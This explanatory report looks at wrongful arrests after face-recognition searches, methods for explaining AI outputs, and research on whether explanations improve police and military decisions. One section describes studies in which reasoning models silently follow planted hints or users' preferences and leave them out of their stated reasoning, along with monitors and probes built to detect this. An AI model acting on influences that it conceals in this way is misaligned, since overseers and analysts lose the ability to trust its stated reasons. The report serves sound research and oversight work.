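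An examiner can avoid this influence by judging the faces before seeing the software's output and having someone else combine the two judgements afterwards. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested both humans and algorithms, and Howard and colleagues cite it as evidence that combining independent judgements improves accuracy. Combining them helps because people and algorithms make partly different mistakes, so one can offset the other.

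In a database search, the gain is probably smaller. The software has already selected the candidates for their high scores, so the scores are little help in spotting a false match. Checking the candidates with a different algorithm might work better.

The choice of examiner also matters. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found that super-recognisers, who are naturally exceptional at identifying faces, were about as accurate as forensic examiners, but decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards answering "same person". Forensic examiners worked slowly and showed no such leaning, so they are the safer choice when a false match could put someone in jail.

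### Two arrests and the checks that would have prevented them

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store car park, then learned it was stolen. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". They then showed the buyer and his brother a photo line-up. Reason found no sign that they investigated further before Richardson's arrest.

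Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller handed over the car. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume the face search had been the deciding factor.

The line-up may have looked like separate confirmation, but it had a flaw that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest. The software chooses a candidate who resembles the culprit. Police then add photographs of people who resemble the candidate, not the culprit. The candidate is therefore likely to look the most like the culprit, and an honest witness may pick him for the same reason the software did.

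Police in Fargo, North Dakota, made a similar mistake with Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that a search linked her to video of a woman using a fake military identity card to withdraw money. The officer appears to have compared the video only with Lipps's driver's licence photograph and social media accounts before approving the arrest. Her bank records later showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent at least four months in custody. (The article gives four, five and six months in different places.)

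In both cases, police compared the face again when they needed evidence that could distinguish the culprit from an innocent look-alike. Time cards and bank records can do this, but a line-up or a second photograph usually can't. Asking Richardson's employer whether he had been at work would have taken little effort compared with the harm of 86 days in jail, but the police did not suffer the consequences of failing to ask.

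Even a correct face match can lead police to the wrong person. In another Jacksonville case, a sex offender sent an undercover officer photographs that he had taken from a stranger's Facebook page. Biometric Update reports that police ran the photographs through face recognition software and arrested the man they showed, a supermarket assistant manager. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, but he had not sent them.

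### Rules and missing numbers

Police leaders already accept that a face search cannot justify an arrest by itself. The sheriff of Jacksonville said of an earlier case that he would "probably kick" a detective out of his office for offering a search result as grounds for arrest. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the Florida database, says that results are never "matches" and require independent investigation. Eurasia Review reports that a 2024 settlement in Detroit requires police to have evidence independent of the software's lead before they seek a warrant.

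Such rules protect people only if evidence that depends on the same resemblance doesn't count as independent. Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime without the software's suggestion. The line-up in Richardson's case would fail that test, because the software's suggestion determined whose photograph was in it. A second officer's agreement that the faces look alike isn't independent evidence either.

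By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 after false face matches. The true number could be much higher, because a case is counted only if someone discovers that a face search led to the arrest.

The number of searches is mostly unpublished too, so nobody can calculate how often a search ends in a wrongful arrest. The partial figures suggest heavy use. British police make more than 25,000 searches of stored images a month in one national database. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found nearly 60,000 searches by untrained users across seven federal agencies. Fifteen known cases could therefore reflect a very low error rate per search or a very low rate of discovery. (Error rates also differ by ethnicity and sex, as a later section explains.)

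A department could measure its reviewers' errors without waiting for another wrongful arrest. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as look-alikes who died before it happened. If a reviewer chose one, the department would know at once that the match was false.

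## What kinds of explanation can a system give, and are they faithful?

An explanation accompanies a recommendation and describes why the system made it or what it is based on. Face-search software usually gives little more than a similarity score. Other systems show which facts raised a person's risk score, highlight part of an image, describe similar past cases, cite documents or give reasons in prose.

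The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), listed questions that users want answered, including why a system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it fails and when they can trust it. Different methods answer different questions, and an officer can easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

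### Faithful, true and understandable

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. It is true if its statements about people and events are correct, and understandable if its intended reader can follow it. It can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Suppose software gives a man a high risk score for violence because his police record contains an arrest for assault. The police had in fact arrested another man with the same name. An officer might receive any of these explanations:

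| Explanation | Faithful to the model | True of the world | Understandable to the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of 400 coded variables, including the arrest, with the exact effect of each on the score | yes | no | no |
| A technical paper on the causes of violence, which the software never used | no | yes | no |
| "He has threatened his neighbours", which he hasn't, and the software has no data on threats | no | no | yes |
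| "He has an arrest for assault" | yes | no | yes |

The last explanation is false but useful, because an officer who checks the arrest can discover the mistake. An explanation that is true and easy to follow but unfaithful could do more harm. If the software gave the man's recent job loss as the reason, the officer could confirm the job loss and trust the score more, even though the score was still based on another man's arrest.

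### A score simple enough to read

Imagine software that scores a person's risk of further violence from 0 to 100 using two facts: whether they were arrested for violence in the past year, and whether they have breached a court order. Police regularly visit anyone who scores 50 or more.

| | No breach | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 10 | 20 |
| Arrest | 30 | 60 |

This table is the whole model, so it is a complete and faithful explanation. Anyone can see from it that the two facts together add more than the sum of their separate effects. In 2022, Spain's VioGén system was also simple enough that someone with its weights could reproduce a score by hand.

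Readable models can still be wrong, and they quickly become hard to read as they grow. Two yes/no facts have four possible combinations, and VioGén's 35 indicators have about 34 billion. People can follow a model with that many indicators only if it uses a simple rule, such as adding up weights.

### Dividing the score among its inputs

For models too complex to read, feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between a person's score and a reference score.

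A man with an arrest and a breach scores 60, and someone with neither scores 10, so there are 50 points to divide. If the arrest is counted first, it adds 20 points and the breach then adds 30. If the breach is counted first, it adds 10 and the arrest then adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives the arrest 30 points and the breach 20.

The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

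The sum covers every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S take this person's values. The second bracket is therefore what input i adds to the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, every such share is one half:

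φ(arrest) = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30

φ(breach) = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20

The Shapley value averages a fact's contribution over the different orders in which the facts can be added, so it doesn't give the effect of removing one fact from this man's record. Without the arrest he would have scored 20, but an officer who learns that the arrest contributed 30 points may assume that he would have scored 30.

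Another method, LIME, approximates a complex model in the neighbourhood of one case. It creates variations of the case, records the model's output for each, gives more weight to the variations closest to the original, and fits a simple formula to the results. If LIME weights all four combinations in the table equally, the formula is

score = 5 + 30 (if there is an arrest) + 20 (if there is a breach).

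The contributions match the Shapley values in this example, but the formula gives the man 55 instead of 60. If LIME gives almost no weight to the person with neither fact, who resembles him least, the contributions become 40 and 30. The new formula gives the man the correct score of 60, but the person with neither fact gets −10. So the explanation depends on how LIME defines the neighbourhood, and an officer who sees only the contributions can't tell which definition LIME used.

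### Inputs that go together

Feature attribution becomes harder to interpret when inputs are correlated, as they usually are. Suppose a simpler version of the software uses only the arrest record and gives 60 points to people with an arrest and 20 to everyone else. Half of the people it assesses have an arrest, so the average score is 40. Police files also record home district, which the software ignores. Half of the people assessed live in a heavily patrolled district, where 80% have an arrest, compared with 20% elsewhere.

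A man from that district who has been arrested scores 60, 20 points above average. How many of those 20 points the software attributes to the district depends on which version of the Shapley value it computes.

| Facts taken into account | Interventional version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Arrest only | 60 | 60 |
| District only | 40 | 52 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| **Credit to the arrest** | **20** | **14** |
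| **Credit to the district** | **0** | **6** |

The interventional version sets the district to the man's own and draws the arrest record from the whole population. The average score stays at 40 because the model ignores the district. The conditional version uses the average score of people who live in that district, which is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52. The district gets credit because it helps predict the arrest record.

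*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. But Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of adult convictions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application.

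Either version could mislead an officer. Seeing 6 points for the district, an officer could conclude that the software penalises people for where they live, although it never uses that information. Seeing zero, an officer could conclude that the district is irrelevant, although heavy patrolling there may have produced the arrests that raise people's scores. An officer can't interpret either number if the display labels it a "SHAP value" without naming the version.

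### What would have changed the score?

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In the two-fact model, the man with a score of 60 would have scored 20 without the arrest, or 30 without the breach. Either change would have put him below the threshold for police visits.

This explains why the system didn't recommend something else, and it identifies facts worth checking. If the arrest turns out to be another man's, the officer knows the software's own rule no longer justifies the visits.

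However, software may have many counterfactuals to choose from. An officer who sees only the one about the arrest may not check the record of the breach, although an error there would also have changed the outcome. Some counterfactuals describe impossible changes, such as a lower age. A counterfactual also describes how the model behaves, so it is not evidence that the man would have been less dangerous if he had obeyed the court order.

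A system can also explain a recommendation by showing similar past cases and how they turned out. These help an officer judge whether the current case is unusual, but they are a faithful explanation only if the system reached its recommendation by comparing cases. It may instead have looked them up afterwards.

Showing a few cases can also mislead the officer. If 30% of comparable men were violent again, about 22% of random selections of three would include at least two who were. The officer might then think that most such men reoffend.

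### Heat maps over images

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. The basic version computes a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Suppose a system identifies a car in surveillance footage as the make used in a robbery, and the map highlights the car. An officer looking at the map will probably conclude that the system recognised something distinctive about the car.

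In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. First, they replaced the model's learned values with random ones, layer by layer, and looked for changes in the map. Second, they trained a copy of the model on images with shuffled labels. The copy memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so a faithful map of it should have looked quite different from a map of the original model.

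When the researchers randomised the model, maps from the basic gradient method changed, as did those from GradCAM, which works from one of the model's last layers. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the numbers behind the map changed a good deal, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

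Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training. The map of the surveillance footage might therefore highlight the car only because it has clear edges.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the first test's results depend on the images and the task. When each image contained more than one object but only one determined the correct label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows what the correct map of a complex model looks like. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to software that locates objects in images, which is closer to what the police and armed forces use.

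Passing these tests means only that a map depends on the model. Even a faithful map shows where the important pixels are, but not which feature there influenced the model's output. If the map highlights the car's bumper, the model could be responding to a badge, a dent or a shadow.

### Sources and reasons from language models

Language models can cite sources for a written assessment. Typically, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages, which it uses to write an answer with references. An officer can open a cited report and check whether it supports the claim without knowing how the model works. But a report that supports the claim isn't necessarily what led the model to make it.

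Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether these steps are faithful by asking a question twice, once without a hint and once with one that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, according to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which acted as judge. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords related to the hint. The results for five of the models were:

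| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (judge) | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Averaged over all 12 models, keywords appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in the final answer in only about 28.6%. Keyword searches are a crude measure, but the gap is large. The two models that the judge scored highest almost never mentioned the hint in their final answers, so an officer who reads only those answers would miss most of the disclosures in their reasoning.

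Disclosure also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those citing a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Expert opinions and earlier assessments commonly influence intelligence reports, so the two lower figures may be more relevant to such reports.

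These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A second method, which required only a keyword, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the judge's criterion that the reasoning actually rely on the hint. Models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time but often gave other grounds for their answer.

The wording of the hints may also matter. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit.

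Newer commercial models have the same problem. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions they could usually answer correctly. All of them followed simple hints to wrong answers. Depending on the model, they did so without acknowledging the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answers with no hint. The difference was largest for GPT-5.5.

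When a model had to do a calculation to find out which answer the hint suggested, the rate of following the hint without acknowledging it fell close to the no-hint rate for most models. This is probably because models have to write out calculations they can't do in one step. Chains of thought may therefore be more informative about difficult steps than about simple influences. A model needs no calculation to follow a commander's stated opinion, so it could adopt that opinion without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

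Such an opinion might also reach the model through a document. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions together with signs of the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The signs were either in the user's message or in material retrieved by a software tool. Among answers that matched the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer when the signs were in retrieved material than when they were in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

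Part of this difference may be coincidence. Each preference had only two sides, so some answers would have matched it without being influenced by it, and there was no influence to mention in the reasoning behind them. If retrieved material affects answers less than the user's own words do, coincidental matches would make up a larger share of the answers that match a preference in retrieved material.

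Asking the models for sources did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues instructed them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. They measured how often answers matched a preference that was not recorded in the reasoning, and compared the rates for preferences in retrieved material and in user messages. The gap between the two rates narrowed for seven models but widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded matches with preferences in user messages became more common.

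Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for signs that an answer had followed a preference. Given one transcript in which it had and one in which it hadn't, this monitor would rank the pair correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the monitor the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by no more than two percentage points.

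A model that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged most of Young's hints, and in the test by Dhoot and colleagues it had one of the lowest rates of following a cue without acknowledging it. But in the experiment by Gema and colleagues, it often followed preferences and seldom recorded a decision to do so. An army that tests a model for one kind of influence therefore can't assume that the model's reasoning will disclose others.

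Analysts can check for a suspected influence, such as the commander's email, without relying on the model's stated reasons. They can remove the email, ask for the assessment again several times, and see whether the conclusion changes. Vardi and Sedoc use similar consistency tests and note that a model's explanation may not reveal that its recommendation depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

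### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is doing from its internal activity instead of its written reasons. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model from that activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that, before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would use a hint. These probes did about as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

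A probe might one day warn an analyst that something other than the cited evidence influenced an assessment. But it needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies often don't give their customers. It must also be trained on examples of the influence it is meant to detect, so it may miss influences that its designers didn't anticipate.

Sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious tool, break a model's internal activity into components that researchers can try to match with concepts such as "weapon" or "vehicle". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had important parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on a measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They also did about as well when researchers used the components to alter the model's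 behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

Like a saliency map, a component can look meaningful without reflecting what the model has learned. If a display showed an officer the concept "weapon" as active inside a model, that would be weak evidence that the model had recognised a weapon. Interpretability tools can help specialists investigate a model, but they can't yet give an operator a reliable explanation of why it made a particular recommendation.

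### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA designed its explainable AI programme for people who use AI, such as analysts and operators of autonomous systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three main challenges: building models that are easier to explain, designing effective ways to present explanations, and understanding what people need psychologically from explanations. Eleven teams worked on the first two challenges, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies.

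The programme began by assuming that more accurate models are generally harder to explain. Some of its research suggested that training a system to produce explanations can also make it more accurate, but it remained unclear how often this happens. The psychology team reviewed theories of explanation but could not turn them into a working computer model of how people understand explanations.

When the programme ended, its managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. They compared AI to a doctor, who explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They also found that it was still difficult to measure whether an explanation works, and that doing so required carefully designed user studies. One of its research teams reported that people formed very inaccurate ideas of how an AI worked and often kept them.

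The managers were also intrigued by a finding that users trusted a system more when it could take their advice as well as explain itself.

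## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

An explanation can be faithful and easy to follow without improving the decision it accompanies. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) gives early evidence of this from a military task. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and judged with the help of an automated aid whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

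The explanation therefore counteracted algorithm aversion but also encouraged over-reliance, which is a risk with any general account of a system's errors. For example, operators who learn that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people will make better decisions if they then look for shadows whenever the aid reports a soldier. If they only become more forgiving of its mistakes, they will follow more of its advice without getting better at recognizing when it is wrong.

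### Any explanation can raise trust

The content of an explanation may hardly matter to how much people trust a recommender system. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two survey experiments with a mock version of software that the Dutch police use to advise the public. The first, with 717 people, tested an explanation of the procedure, a reason for the recommendation, and both together. Every version raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the result a person wanted. The paper concludes that explanations strengthen trust in any form, perhaps because people see that the government is making an effort to explain.

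If people trust a system more simply because it gives an explanation, they would also trust a worse system more if it gave one. By Jacovi and Miller's standard, this extra trust is unwarranted because the system's quality did not cause it. A police force that judged explanations by their effect on public trust would count almost any explanation as a success.

### Accepting more advice, right or wrong

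In many early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI and its explanations than alone, which seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. With such an AI, anything that makes people follow its recommendations more often also makes them more accurate.

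Bansal and colleagues therefore used AIs that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

Some participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for an answer to a logic question. In some versions, the explanation also included support for the second most likely answer.

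On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. With an explanation of the answer added, they were right 88% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found no significant improvement from any type of explanation on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, these averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an explanation leads someone to accept one more of the AI's 42 right answers on the beer reviews, and one more of its 8 wrong ones. Their total score stays the same, but under-reliance falls by 1/42, or 2.4 percentage points, while over-reliance rises by 1/8, or 12.5 points. If accepting wrong advice does more harm than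 rejecting right advice, the explanation has made their decisions worse overall.

The book reviews were an exception. There, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on the AI less.

Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% called the AI's help useful when it came with human-prepared explanations that showed both sides in doubtful cases, compared with 57% when it came with only a confidence score. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. An army that asked its analysts which version they preferred might pay for explanations that don't make the analysts more accurate.

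### When an explanation makes checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

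In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes. In large mazes (50-by-50 grids), it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. If the published estimate is in log-odds, the odds of following a wrong recommendation were nearly six times as high without the path, with a plausible range of about 2 to 16 times.

Other participants received the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"). They followed wrong recommendations about as often as participants who received no explanation. The directions contained enough information to reveal an error, but they were hard to trace through a large maze.

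In a third experiment, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong recommendation. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong recommendations each, so the true rate of over-reliance may not be zero. In a fourth experiment, over-reliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results fit the earlier calculation, in which an analyst stopped checking because a 5-minute check saved only 2 minutes on average. If an explanation identified the decisive record and cut the check to 1 minute, checking would be worthwhile again. But if the quicker check caught only 40% of errors, it would save 0.8 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes, and the analyst would have no reason to do it.

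The maze experiments show what an explanation can achieve when it reveals the AI's mistake, but not how often a real system would provide such an explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations and included visible proof of the mistake with each wrong recommendation. A real AI can instead give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

### What the meta-analysis found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations or confidence scores did not account for the differences between experiments.

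The people who identified 74.6% of fake hotel reviews did far better than people without help, but they still fail this demanding standard. If the law requires an officer to make the decision, the police may care more about whether adding an explanation to the recommendation improves the officer's decisions. The meta-analysis provides only indirect evidence on this, because it compares experiments that differed in many other ways. Experiments that assign explanations at random, like the two just described, provide better evidence.

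Explanations might work better if people could learn from them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same data and found that most participants never found out whether their answers were right. The table shows, in standard deviations, how people working with an AI and explanations performed compared with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

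| Condition | Difference from the better of person and AI | 95% interval | Results included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 | 24 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, since none of the experiments varied feedback at random.

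In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants received feedback after every answer, and with explanations they did better than the AI alone or people alone. They did just as well with only a confidence score, so the explanations didn't cause the gain, even though it would look like a success for explanations with feedback in a comparison like the one in the table. In the maze tasks, by contrast, explanations reduced over-reliance although participants received feedback only during practice.

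Other remedies have also had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and classed the effects of various interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six.

### Explanations that cite evidence

Most of this research predates the wide use of large language models. The AI that answered Bansal's logic questions was a much smaller language model and got about a third of them wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions and explain their answers more fluently, which could make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

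*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players working with 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are no longer the strongest available. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always picked the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%, so the teams did better than they could have by only choosing between the agents. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the team nor the agents had the right answer at first, the team still found it. An explanation can therefore be useful even when the recommendation is wrong. Measures based on whether people follow or reject advice would not capture this benefit.

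Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switching. In one case, a team abandoned an answer that one agent supported with 95% confidence and chose the other agent's answer, given with 80% confidence, because a player trusted the second agent's citation more. The second agent's answer was correct.

This is encouraging but doesn't show that the citations caused better decisions. Gor and colleagues note that agents may have written better explanations for easier questions. When they coded the reasons teams gave for revising an answer, explanations accounted for only 4.4%, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the agents.

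The players also responded to superficial features of the explanations. Quotation marks and wording that resembled the question helped predict which explanation they chose, but the best predictors of a right answer were coherent reasoning and signs that the agent had understood the question. An analyst might similarly trust an intelligence assessment because it quotes a report, without checking whether the report supports the conclusion.

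### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. For example, checking a highlighted path through a large maze is quicker than finding one. Similarly, a person can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a sentence in a trusted reference work. But they can't confirm that a film review is favourable from a highlighted phrase, because the rest of the review may contradict it.

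Fok and Weld, who also worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, compiled 29 results from earlier research. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of these results but not in the other 24. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, confidence scores without explanations had achieved the same.

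The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so knowing which explanations had succeeded may have influenced which ones they judged verifiable. The maze experiments are a stronger test because they varied how easily people could check the same information.

| Task and explanation | Can the explanation verify the answer? | Result |
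|---|---|---|
| Large maze, highlighted path | Yes, quickly | Less over-reliance |
| Large maze, written directions | Yes, slowly | No detectable change |
| Beer reviews, highlighted words | No | Better when the AI was right, worse when it was wrong |
| Book reviews, highlighted words | No | Better when the AI was wrong |
| Camouflaged soldiers, reason the aid might err | No | More reliance, even when unwarranted |
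| Quiz questions, cited clues | Partly | More appropriate switching, but cause unclear |

The book reviews fit the account least well. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose an error without proving the right answer, as when software diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They think such cases are rare because AI often makes mistakes for believable reasons. A right answer can also come with a bad reason, so a person who rejects every recommendation with a bad reason will reject some good ones.

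They also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. That is convincing for mazes, because a valid path proves that the exit is right however the AI found it. It is less convincing for the man in the previous section, whose risk score came from someone else's arrest. Confirming that he had lost his job would not show that he was dangerous. When the stated reasons aren't enough to show whether the AI's answer is right, an officer needs to know whether the AI actually relied on them.

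### When nobody can check the answer in time

Some military and police recommendations are easier to verify than others. A time-stamped image can help an analyst check whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, but an officer has no way to prove today that a man will be violent next month. Fok and Weld recognise that no explanation can make a prediction fully verifiable when chance and unknown circumstances affect the outcome.

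An officer can still check the facts behind a prediction. Suppose software flags 1,000 people as high risk, of whom 300 would later be violent. It flagged 50 of the 1,000 only because of errors in their records, and 5 of those 50 would also be violent. If explanations helped officers find and remove all 50, 295 of the remaining 950 would be violent. The share of correct flags would rise only from 30% to 31%, and 655 people would still be wrongly flagged. Correcting the records would be worthwhile because it would spare 45 people unnecessary police attention, but it would barely improve the predictions.

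A decision to strike is even harder, because the facts about a target aren't enough to decide whether to attack it. Added detail made Israeli personnel more willing to approve an AI's targets, but it could at best have helped them verify those facts.

Fok and Weld also question whether reliance should be judged by outcomes. Suppose two men have identical police files and receive the same high score, but only one is later violent. By the usual definition, an officer who accepted both scores relied on the system appropriately in one case and too much in the other, although nothing distinguished the two beforehand. They propose judging reliance by whether the officer went with the system when it was more likely to be right, and with their own judgment when that was more likely to be right.

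This is fairer to the officer, but it requires a record of how accurate the officer and the system have each been in similar cases. Police can build one for face searches by testing staff on photographs of known people. Armies may have no comparable record for strike recommendations in a new war. The proposal also does not account for some errors doing more harm than others. At the four-to-one ratio used earlier, an officer should reject a recommendation that is only 70% likely to be right, even if the officer's own judgement is less accurate.

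### Uses beyond the decision itself

Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that explanations have other uses, such as letting people contest a decision. They mention the right to an explanation often attributed to the European Union's data protection regulation, although a separate directive covers police work on crime.

The person affected by a decision may be able to verify facts that an officer can't. A man whose file lists an arrest that never happened knows the entry is wrong, whereas an officer would have to search the records. An explanation could therefore lead to a corrected decision even if it doesn't make the officer more accurate, provided the man receives it and someone considers his reply. This doesn't protect someone whom an army kills before they can object.

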